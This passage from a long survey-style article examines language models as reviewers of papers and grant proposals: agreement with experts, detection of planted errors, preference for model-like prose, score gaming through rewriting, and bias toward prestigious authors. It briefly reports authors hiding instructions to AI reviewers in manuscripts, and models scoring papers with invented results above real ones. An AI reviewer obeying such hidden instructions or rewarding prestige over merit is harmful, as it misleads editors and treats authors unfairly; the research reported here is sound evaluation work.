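Losing 32 of the best 100 applications is a serious loss, but some of it comes from the experts' own inconsistency, since a second group of three equally good reviewers would put 17 of the same 100 in the lower half. A correlation of 0.6 would be remarkable for applications like these because it is higher than the agreement between two such groups. One model did reach 0.60 on ICLR papers, but human agreement may be higher on papers of that kind, as the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 correlated at 0.55.

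The harm also depends on which applications the funder supports instead. The funder would still award 100 grants, and under the same assumptions the 32 replacements would be applications that the experts ranked between 101st and about 150th. If the experts can barely tell the 60th application from the 130th, research as a whole may lose little, but the 32 applicants would still lose their grants because of a model's mistake.

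Rejecting only the 100 applications the model ranked lowest would be much safer than making a larger cut. It would lose about 4 of the experts' top 100, while rejecting 100 at random would lose about 10. A human check like la Caixa's might recover some of those four.

Real scores will not fit these assumptions exactly. A model would lose fewer good applications than the table shows if it easily recognises hopeless ones but can't rank the rest, and it could lose more if it consistently undervalues one kind of excellent project. The calculation also treats a rank correlation as an ordinary one, which overstates the losses for the 0.26 and 0.60 models by about one application.

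### Whether models find real errors

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to each review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, with rates ranging from 17.5% to 100% across the models. A model and an expert can give a paper the same score for different reasons, so researchers also test whether models notice particular flaws.

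Harsh reviews of published articles may be justified, since good journals print flawed papers and human reviewers may well have demanded major revisions to earlier drafts of the same articles. But a model that recommends major revision or rejection for all 200 articles doesn't help an editor choose between them. Most of the OpenAI models in Verma's study had the opposite fault and accepted nearly everything.

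Hamroun then inserted one methodological or statistical flaw into each article. The weakest model found 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest found 60.5%.

Some models also report errors that aren't there. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three open models the full texts of articles from eight journals and asked whether they contained clear errors. The models flagged most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible errors, both too complex to settle. If an editor had to investigate every flagged article, the model would create more work than it saved.

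AI reviewers differ too much in how many errors they find for an editor to trust or distrust them as a group. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Two open models trained to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% in one test and GPT-5.5 found 60.5%, while Claude Code, an agent that can work through a task in many steps, found 73.3%.

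Different models also find different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions are hard to notice because a reader has to know what should be there. An editor who combined the systems would also get false alarms from each of them, which Litvak did not count.

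Human reviewers are not very good at finding planted errors either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors. These trials used different papers and errors, so the results are not directly comparable, but the best current systems probably find more planted errors than a typical reviewer.

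Planted errors tend to be definite mistakes in one place, because a researcher has to be able to insert them and check whether a review mentions them. A badly chosen question or an unnecessary study is much harder to plant, so planted errors are not a random sample of real ones.

### Altered grant proposals

Grant proposals pose a different problem because reviewers have to judge work that has not happened yet. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) damaged six real EPSRC computer science proposals in 42 ways. Some changes inflated the budget or removed the reasons for a cost. Others extended the project beyond the call's time limit or set an unrealistic schedule. The rest weakened the team's competence or the proposal's alignment, clarity or expected impact.

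The researchers compared three ways of using a model. In the first, the model read the whole proposal at once, often more than 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second, it reviewed related sections separately. In the third, a "council" of five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, wrote reviews and ranked each other's work before a chair combined the results. Three other models then judged whether each review had criticised the planted flaw.

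Reviewing each proposal section by section worked best for finding flaws and gave the most reliable scores. The council, in which one model was given several personalities, cost much more to run and did no better than a single reading of the whole proposal. These personalities may not provide the independent opinions that make a human panel useful.

The systems readily found problems with alignment but largely missed flaws in clarity, such as unexplained abbreviations. Perhaps this is because models can interpret abbreviations that would confuse a human reader. Experienced UKRI reviewers found the models' comments mostly valid, but thought they concentrated on compliance with the rules and neglected the proposal as a whole. The study covered only six proposals, all from one university department, so it can't establish how often models would miss such flaws elsewhere. But funders should not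 assume that a model that can check a budget can also judge whether a project makes sense.

Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered papers so that their results, interpretations and claims were no longer consistent with one another, then tested a range of systems that write reviews automatically. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. The AAAI-26 system did better, finding most of the errors planted in papers. The two studies used different systems and flaws, so an institution can't assume that either result applies to its own model without testing that model.

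### Whether the written reviews are useful

The most favourable evidence for model-written reviews comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared a model with human reviewers working under unusually good conditions. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a full draft and suggest improvements before the author submits it to a journal. In a survey of 74 authors, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality.

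The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

King and Worthington used GPT-5.5 to judge pairs of reviews because it came from a different company than the model that had written one review in each pair. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that a model had written one of the reviews in each.

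*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) compared pairs of reviews, one written by a model and one by a human. Editors preferred the model's review in 26 of 30 judgements, and GPT-5.5 preferred it in every pair. The model's reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and cited no fabricated sources.

The model-written reviews still won after King and Worthington had a model rewrite the human reviews in the style of AI, which tested whether GPT-5.5 was just favouring another model's style. They also won among reviews of similar length. GPT-5.5 made its overall choice without seeing the manuscript, which could favour a review that sounds convincing but is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the model's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when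 it received the manuscript.

Critics have focused on who judged the reviews. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports complaints that a model had chosen the criteria for comparing the reviews, that almost all the papers were quantitative, and that the editors may have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) argues that an editor who has not studied the paper closely cannot judge the scientific depth of a review.

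These objections weaken the claim that models beat people at every part of reviewing. The editors' verdict also rests on a small sample, because the 30 human judgements covered only ten papers. But the objections don't account for the models' lower rate of incorrect claims, and Erz agrees that models are excellent at reviewing drafts. The study gives authors who want to improve a paper before submitting it good reason to ask a model to review it.

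### Why comparisons of reviews disagree

King and Worthington mention two other recent comparisons with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews came from models. They rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

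The results may conflict partly because the studies measured different things. An editor may rate a review highly because it is clear, polite and well organised, even if it covers fewer kinds of problem than human reviewers do. The systems also differ. King and Worthington used Claude at its maximum reasoning setting, and a weaker model or a vaguer prompt could give a much poorer review. The quality of the human reviews varies between studies too, but King and Worthington's human reviewers were well paid, which makes their result more impressive.

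Ratings of a review also depend on the rater's situation. Li cites a study by Lemberger and others in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors know their papers better than an editor does, but they may also prefer a review that asks less of them. At AAAI-26, authors liked the model's reviews on most criteria, but Li points out that they did not have to answer every comment, whereas journal authors usually do. A list of 30 suggestions is helpful if the author can ignore 20 of them, but answering every one for an editor is exhausting. Li found no study of how model-written reviews affect review and revision at an ordinary journal.

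King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewing. They list other worries from earlier research, including failure to reward novelty, bias towards famous authors, hidden instructions in manuscripts and unclear responsibility for errors. Dolan warns that science could become more uniform if everyone relied on the same models for criticism.

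*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how often reviews of the same ICLR paper raised the same problems. The overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027, and the average number of new problems contributed by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Pairs of reviews that a detector attributed to language models overlapped more than other pairs. This pattern is what one would expect if reviewers were consulting similar models, though other changes at the conference may have contributed to the rise. Three model-written reviews can give an editor less information than reviews by three different people, even if each is better than a typical human review.

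### A good review and a good decision

A useful review gives authors a list of things to fix. To make a good decision, an editor also needs to know which problems are serious and how the paper compares with others. Suppose a model makes 20 comments on a paper, of which 15 are helpful and five are wrong. The authors may be happy with the review because they can use the 15 and ignore the rest, but an editor who rejects the paper because of one of the wrong comments has made a bad decision.

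King and Worthington studied reviews that help authors. The rapidPeer service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a certain standard. Turner draws the same distinction and argues that an accountable person must decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. In one of King and Worthington's proposals, authors would submit a model's review with their paper, but an editor would still make the decision.

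A model's score can also bear little relation to its written criticism. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), researchers changed five numbers in the text of each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. For each of three models, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, though some may only have repeated it in a summary without noticing the contradiction. The average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

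The researchers then removed the experiments and tables from the papers. The score from Claude Opus fell by about 6 points and the score from Claude Sonnet by about 2.5, but the score from Claude Haiku, the smallest of the three, did not fall. A journal that ranked submissions by Haiku's scores would rank a paper stripped of its evidence as highly as the original. An editor might notice the problem by reading the review, but the purpose of ranking is to save the editor from reading 1,000 reviews.

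Model scores can still be useful for decisions. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers presented at two major finance meetings in 2024, then checked which appeared in the top three finance journals over the next two years. The model's training data ended before the meetings, so it could not have included the outcomes. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be published, after accounting for the authors' reputations.

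Only the model's scores for correctness and exposition helped to predict publication. Its scores for originality and significance did not, even when Lu and colleagues gave it a guide for referees that stressed importance. They found the same pattern in accounting papers and with the newer GPT-5. They conclude that a model can do the technical check while people judge the contribution.

A journal could ask the model for a correctness score alone and have a specialist examine the papers that score lowest. If it instead asked for one overall score and rejected the lower half, it would be deciding which papers were important based on the model's judgement of their correctness and writing.

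## Whether models favour prose that reads like their own

If a model's score depends partly on how a paper is written, authors who have a model write or polish their papers may gain an unfair advantage. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score model-written text above human text of equal quality. Equal quality matters because a model-written paper can also score higher for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. An editor who mistakes one of these reasons for self-preference may try to fix the wrong problem.

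Which papers benefit also depends on how far the preference extends. If each model favoured only its own output, a paper polished with ChatGPT would gain when an OpenAI model reviewed it but not when Claude did. If models favoured any prose with the wording and structure typical of language models, the paper would gain with either reviewer, and so would a paper by a person who happens to write that way.

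### What can be mistaken for self-preference

A model reviewer may simply favour polished writing, as people do. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, cite preliminary evidence that people rate the same scientific content lower when the English reads less like a native speaker's. If a model and an expert both score a clearer text higher by the same amount, the model is not favouring the text for resembling its own prose.

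Leniency toward weak work can also look like self-preference. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of 1,441 machine-learning papers with human ratings. The model inflated the ratings of weaker papers but came closer to the human reviewers on stronger ones. If many model-assisted papers are weak, such a reviewer will inflate their ratings more than most, even if it has no preference for model-written prose. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), model-written reviews at ICLR 2026 gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human reviews. This suggests that the models were more generous, but it isn't evidence of favouritism because the comparison doesn't separate papers written with a model's help from those written without it.

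Papers written with a model's help may also be better or worse than others on average. Inexperienced authors may rely on models more, while careful authors may use them to catch mistakes. A gap between the average scores of assisted and unassisted papers is therefore weak evidence of whether the reviewer favours prose like its own.

### Choosing between two abstracts of one paper

Showing a model two descriptions of the same paper is one way to rule out differences between papers. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, did this with 100 research papers. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, read the papers without their abstracts and wrote new abstracts of roughly the original length. The same models then saw a human abstract and a model-written one, and had to recommend one paper for a literature review. They saw each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick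 whichever text comes first.

On average, the models chose GPT-4's abstract over the human one 78% of the time. Some of that preference may be deserved because GPT-4's abstract may have been better, so Laurito and colleagues asked people to make the same choices without knowing who had written what. They chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, the figures were 60% for models and 49% for people. The gap between models and people was far larger for product descriptions, where models chose GPT-4's text 89% of the time and people 36%.

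Both abstracts describe the same paper, so neither leniency toward weak papers nor a difference in average quality can explain the result. The experiment less effectively rules out the possibility that the models legitimately preferred better writing. Only 13 people took part, with six judging each type of text, and they were research assistants who may have missed merits that a specialist would see. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond to critics in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human abstracts came from real papers and that authors put substantial effort into writing them.

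The task was also quite different from screening. Two abstracts of the same paper differ almost only in wording, so even a slight preference for one style can decide every choice. A model that screens submissions compares different papers, whose content may matter much more than their style.

### A shared taste or a taste for one's own text

In the same data, the five models showed no sign of preferring their own writing to that of other models. They chose their own abstracts over human ones 60.5% of the time and another model's abstracts over human ones 61.5% of the time (Żatuchin, 2026, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*).

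Across the abstracts, product descriptions and film summaries combined, the models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true figure may be zero. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points but could easily have missed one of three points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can repeat the calculations from the public data.

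All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Different models may favour the same prose because its wording is predictable to them. A language model estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it, so some texts are more predictable to it than others. Żatuchin cites a study by Wataoka and others in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to more predictable text, regardless of who wrote it. Models trained on similar material probably find similar wording predictable.

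A model might instead recognise its own output and favour it. Panickssery and others found a link between self-recognition and self-preference in three models that judged summaries. But two later studies found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Recognition should also make a model prefer its own text to other models' text, but Żatuchin did not find this preference. A preference for familiar wording therefore fits the results of the abstract experiment better.

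Wording explains only part of models' self-preference. In another study that Żatuchin cites, researchers rewrote both competing answers in one style, and self-preference fell by only a third to a half. Some of the remaining preference may be justified. On questions with checkable answers, strong models mostly prefer their own answers because those answers are right. That defence is harder to apply to judgements of a paper's importance, which nobody can check in the same way.

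Models also differ in how they treat their own output. In a study of 20 models judging pairs of equal quality, eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. Other researchers found that models favoured text from their own model family by roughly 3 to 12 percentage points. An average over many models is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and a journal needs to test the model it plans to use.

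Labelling a text as the judging model's own work was alone enough to change its score, so a journal that asks authors to disclose which model they used should remove that statement before a model scores the paper.

### When a model writes the whole paper

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, studied complete papers instead of abstracts. They collected 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had a system built on two DeepSeek models write a paper from the keywords of each one. The system searched the literature, chose an idea, designed experiments, predicted their results instead of running them, and wrote the text. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers did not let a model-written paper report a larger improvement than the matching human paper. Three models then scored all the papers out of ten.

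| Reviewing model | Average, human papers | Average, model-written papers | Pairs where the model-written paper scored higher | Pairs where the human paper scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 42% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 43% | 29% |

The largest advantage came from GPT-5.5, not from the reviewer made by the same company as the writing system. This again suggests a shared taste. But the two papers in each pair covered the same topic with different ideas and experiments, so the scores alone can't show that the reviewers were responding to prose.

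To test the effect of wording separately, the researchers had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content, including the reported results. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The model-written papers had an advantage of about the same size, so wording may explain much of that advantage.

The researchers also asked thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science to judge the 15 pairs in which the reviewing models had favoured the model-written paper most strongly. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing which paper a model had written. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model's in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

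This result clearly conflicts with the models' verdicts on those pairs, but it is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems. The percentages represent 17 judgements against 10, with three ties. If the annotators had no preference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The choice of pairs matters even more. Any noisy reviewer will look wrong where its scores are most extreme, because its errors are likely to be largest there. A random sample of the 100 pairs would have been a fairer test.

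The study does show a danger that has little to do with self-preference. The model-written papers reported experiments nobody had run, yet all three reviewers gave them higher average scores than real research. A journal that ranked submissions by these scores would often put invented results above real ones.

### How weak papers create the appearance of favouritism

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences, using characteristic vocabulary to identify text written with substantial help from a model. At first glance, the averages for ICLR 2024 and 2025 suggest that reviewers who had such help favour papers written with it.

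| Paper | Average from unassisted reviews | Average from assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no help from a model | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Substantial help from a model | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups of papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for assisted papers. This gap barely changed when the researchers accounted for differences between research areas.

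An invented example shows how such a gap can arise without favouritism. Suppose that people and models both give strong papers a 6, but people give weak papers a 4 and models give them a 5. Neither considers who wrote a paper. Suppose also that 30% of human papers are weak, compared with 70% of assisted papers.

People then give human papers an average of 5.4 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4), and models give them 5.7 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5). Assisted papers average 4.6 from people (0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4) and 5.3 from models (0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5).

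| | Human papers | Assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average from people | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Average from models | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Models' extra generosity | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The models are lenient toward weak papers, whether or not they were assisted, and more of the assisted papers are weak. This makes the models seem to favour assisted papers by 0.4 points, close to the 0.38 in the real data. The apparent favouritism disappears if an analyst compares weak papers only with weak papers, and strong only with strong.

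An editor would need a different remedy for each problem. In the example, the models still put every strong paper above every weak one, so ranking the papers would give the editor the same order from models as from people. True self-preference would place assisted papers above human-written papers of equal quality, and ranking would not correct that.

To see which explanation fits the real data, Sharma and colleagues first looked at papers with both assisted and unassisted reviews, because comparing two reviews of the same paper removes many differences between papers. Among these papers, the extra generosity toward assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, which was not quite statistically significant.

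Even this comparison doesn't remove the effect in the invented example, because a lenient reviewer's scores differ most from other people's on weak papers. So the researchers also grouped papers by quality, using the score from one randomly chosen human review, which they left out of the comparison. Assisted reviews were clearly more generous to the weakest papers, and assisted papers were most common in that group. Within the four quality groups, from lowest to highest, the extra generosity toward assisted papers was 0.04, 0.08, −0.09 and 0.37 points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

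This is good evidence that favouritism did not cause most of the original gap, but it can't rule out a small bias. Despite the large number of reviews, the four groups contained only 173, 66, 65 and 29 assisted papers, so the comparison could easily miss a bias of a few tenths of a point. Another analysis, which compared scores across papers instead of within each one, still found extra leniency toward assisted papers of middling quality. A single human score is also a rough measure of quality, so some weak papers were probably put in the wrong group.

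The assisted reviews also came from people, who could have changed or ignored a model's verdict. When GPT-4o reviewed papers on its own, it seemed to favour assisted papers by 0.63 points across all ICLR 2025 submissions. The difference was −0.04 among accepted papers, and it was also close to zero in the other two conferences' samples, which were mostly accepted papers.

GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, which helps explain this pattern. A reviewer that gave every paper the same score would be useless for screening. Even without preferring model-written prose, it would seem to favour whichever group human reviewers had marked lower, by exactly the difference between the two groups' average human scores.

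Random assignment would give a firmer answer than any of these adjustments. Researchers could get one from the ICML experiment that Dudík describes by comparing how its two policies affected assisted and unassisted papers, although neither policy let reviewers delegate their verdicts.

### Whether rewriting alone raises a score

If model reviewers reward certain wording, authors have a reason to rewrite their papers to use it, even if models do not recognise or favour their own writing. Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to model reviewers in their manuscripts. Such instructions have swayed model reviewers, including in tests by Zhu and colleagues. Venues such as ICML have responded by forbidding them and can desk-reject papers that contain them.

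Rewriting a paper's visible text breaks no conference's rules, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. In its test, two OpenAI models rewrote 60 ICLR papers, using a model's first review of each paper as a guide. The rewriting cost about 25 cents a paper and raised scores from three model reviewers by an average of 0.45 points out of ten. The rewriting models mostly changed the style, but they sometimes added interpretations that the papers' experiments did not support. OpenAI's reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. They may prefer prose from the company's own models, or they may respond more to any rewriting. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because both rewriting models came from OpenAI.

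*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps to tell these explanations apart because it used rewriting models from two companies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote 120 ICLR papers to sound more assertive, emphasise their evidence and contributions, and use more formal and sophisticated language. The instructions required them to preserve the scientific content. The table shows how the average score out of ten changed under ordinary reviewing instructions.

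| Reviewing model | Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | Rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.14 | +0.19 |

GPT-5.5 did not favour its own rewrites, and every reviewer preferred Opus's. The result depends much more on which model rewrites the paper than on whether the reviewer comes from the same company. An author who picks the wrong model may gain nothing or lose a little.

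When the researchers changed one aspect of the writing at a time, emphasising the reported evidence raised scores by an average of 0.29 points, and playing it down lowered them by 0.30. Making claims about novelty more cautious lowered scores by 0.35 points. More sophisticated vocabulary and sentences had almost no effect. The reviewers' scores thus depended more on how strongly a paper argued its case than on how elegant its prose was.

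When the models were given stricter instructions, to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment, average scores fell by 1.36 points, but the effects of rewriting did not consistently shrink.

If a paper gets one bad review and scores better after a rewrite, that is also weak evidence that the rewrite helped. Papers with very low first scores usually scored higher after rewriting, even when the rewriting model had made the claims more cautious, while papers with very high first scores usually scored lower. Random variation between reviews produces the same pattern, because an unusually low score is likely to be followed by a higher one, and an unusually high score by a lower one.

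### The penalty for cautious wording

Macharla Vasu and colleagues looked more closely at confidence. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers, so a preference for model-written text can't explain a difference in their scores. Six models reviewed the versions separately, and all six gave the confident version the higher score more often. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Sonnet would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%.

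The same researchers compared versions that used vocabulary and phrasing typical of native writers with versions typical of non-native writers. The six reviewers showed no significant preference. This is reassuring for authors who write well in a second language, though the test did not include papers with grammatical mistakes.

The ratios overstate how much confident wording helps an author. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Most of the difference between the confident and cautious versions' scores therefore seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging.

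Some of that penalty may be reasonable. "The drug reduces pain" and "the drug may reduce pain" are different claims, and a reviewer can fairly treat the second as weaker. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep the strength of each claim unchanged, but adding many hedges without weakening any claim is difficult. Still, researchers with uncertain results ought to write cautiously, and a screener that marks them down for it encourages overstatement.

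### Better papers or better scores

Rewriting can raise a paper's score by improving the paper as well as by gaming the reviewer. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes ten rounds in which a model reviewed a paper and then edited it. Scores rose even when the instructions forbade major changes to the content. They rose less when the model could fabricate evidence, perhaps because invented material made the papers inconsistent. The researchers could not tell whether the gains came from real improvements or from gaming the reviewer.

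Li, Gu and colleagues found signs of real improvement in 22 papers that a model had revised in response to model-written reviews. They looked at 174 criticisms that a change to the text could address and that no longer appeared in the second reviews. The revisions had dealt with 81 of these (47%). The other 93 had disappeared although the faults remained in the papers. An editor should still welcome a revision that explains a confusing method, even if the author made it to please a model.

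If only some authors rewrite their papers, those who do not may fall behind. Laurito and colleagues warn that a bias toward model-written text would put people who cannot or will not pay for a leading model at a disadvantage. Rewriting costs 25 cents a paper, so principle or confidentiality may deter more authors than money does. If everyone rewrites, the advantage largely disappears, but papers become more alike. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, rewriting made the abstracts and introductions of different papers 6.5% more similar to one another. Editors would then find it harder to tell from the writing which authors had good reason to be confident.

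### Model-like wording in funded grants

Successful grant applications already contain model-like wording. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) examined the abstracts of 221,425 grants that NIH, UKRI and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded between late 2017 and mid-2026. Naser tracked 68 words and phrases that language models tend to overuse and compared their frequency before and after ChatGPT's release.

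| Funder | Occurrences per 100,000 words before | Occurrences per 100,000 words after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 274.7 | 417.1 | 51.9% |
| NIH | 266.6 | 339.3 | 27.3% |
| UKRI | 224.1 | 344.3 | 53.6% |

The abstracts and their sentences stayed about the same length, so the rise reflects a different choice of words. People used all these words before ChatGPT, and a few heavily assisted abstracts can raise the average considerably, so the rise does not mean that half of the applicants used a model. Naser counted the abstracts with unusually many of these words and estimates that at least 4.0–8.4% of recent NSF abstracts had substantial help from a model, compared with 1.4–3.7% at NIH and 2.8–6.8% at UKRI.

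The frequency of the 68 words has recently fallen at NSF and UKRI but continued to rise at NIH. Where it fell, researchers may be using models less, newer models may use fewer of these words, or authors may have learned to remove them. Word counts can't distinguish these explanations, and detectors of machine-written text have the same problem as models change.

The study also does not show that model-like wording helps an application win, because it includes no rejected applications. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and supports 100, eight of which have model-like prose. If 80 of the 1,000 had such prose, their success rate was 10%, the same as everyone else's. If 160 had it, only 5% succeeded, and the wording may have been a handicap. If 40 had it, 20% succeeded, and the wording may have helped. Data on funded applications alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

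Even if applications written with a model's help succeeded more often, that would not show that reviewers liked the wording, since stronger applicants might use models more. A funder would have to compare funded and rejected applications of similar quality, and separate those that a model had screened from those that only people had read. The Open University researchers who have access to UKRI's unfunded applications could make at least the first comparison.

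## Prestige, gender and unconventional ideas

Authors can reword a paper to suit a model reviewer, but they can't easily change their university, reputation or gender. To find out whether these affect a model's scores, researchers run identity-swap experiments, in which they give a model the same paper several times and change only the author's name, university or career record. Any consistent difference in the scores must then come from the author's details.

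### The same paper under different names

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, had four models rate 330 economics papers, each in 27 versions. One version was anonymous, 20 had different authors and six had different universities. Half of the authors were leading economists and half had invented names. The models rated each version on a six-point scale, from definite rejection to acceptance without changes.

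GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated papers 0.39 points higher under the name of a leading male economist than when they were anonymous. That is a large effect, because the standard deviation of its ratings across papers was only 0.58. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an extra 0.39 points would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to about the 75th percentile. Gemma and Llama also favoured famous economists, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than anonymous ones.

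Leading women gained less from their names than leading men did. This may reflect fame more than gender, since the models did not penalise invented female names.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with nine models and 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They attributed each paper to eight highly ranked universities, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as Lagos and Savannah State. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, although most comparisons were ties. Among accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the version with the higher-ranked university a better rating in 25.2% of comparisons and a worse one in 7.4%. Long publication records and senior positions also raised ratings. Gender had smaller effects, favouring men in some models and women in others.

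The researchers also looked for preferences that the printed ratings don't show. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a 7, it prints a 6, but its expected rating is 6.4. One small model, Ministral 8B, favoured the higher-ranked university in only 4.3% of comparisons of printed ratings but in 68.6% of comparisons of expected ratings. This measure can count a difference as small as 0.01, so it shows how often the model favoured the higher-ranked university but not by how much. Editors who average many runs to remove random variation will still get ratings that reflect this preference, because the average approaches the expected rating.

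### Which effects could change a decision

To see whether prestige would change decisions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a cut-off for each model based on ICLR's acceptance rate. They then compared each model's decisions on the same papers with and without a named author. The table shows the share of papers whose outcome changed for four of the models.

| Model | Accepted to rejected, higher-ranked university | Accepted to rejected, lower-ranked university | Rejected to accepted, higher-ranked university | Rejected to accepted, lower-ranked university |
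|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 19.0% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

Many outcomes changed whichever kind of university the researchers added, so the totals exaggerate the effect of prestige. The difference between the effects of the two kinds is a better measure. Adding a lower-ranked university changed an additional 4% to 7% of papers from accepted to rejected, and adding a higher-ranked one changed an additional 2% to 6% from rejected to accepted. These effects are substantial, given that the university's name gives no information about a paper's content.

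Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, found much smaller effects across a wider range of sciences. They had GPT-4o mini act as both editor and reviewer for ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, on subjects from microbiology to political science. They attributed the papers to 40 invented names and to Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California. They asked five separate questions 50 times for every combination, which produced about 400,000 responses.

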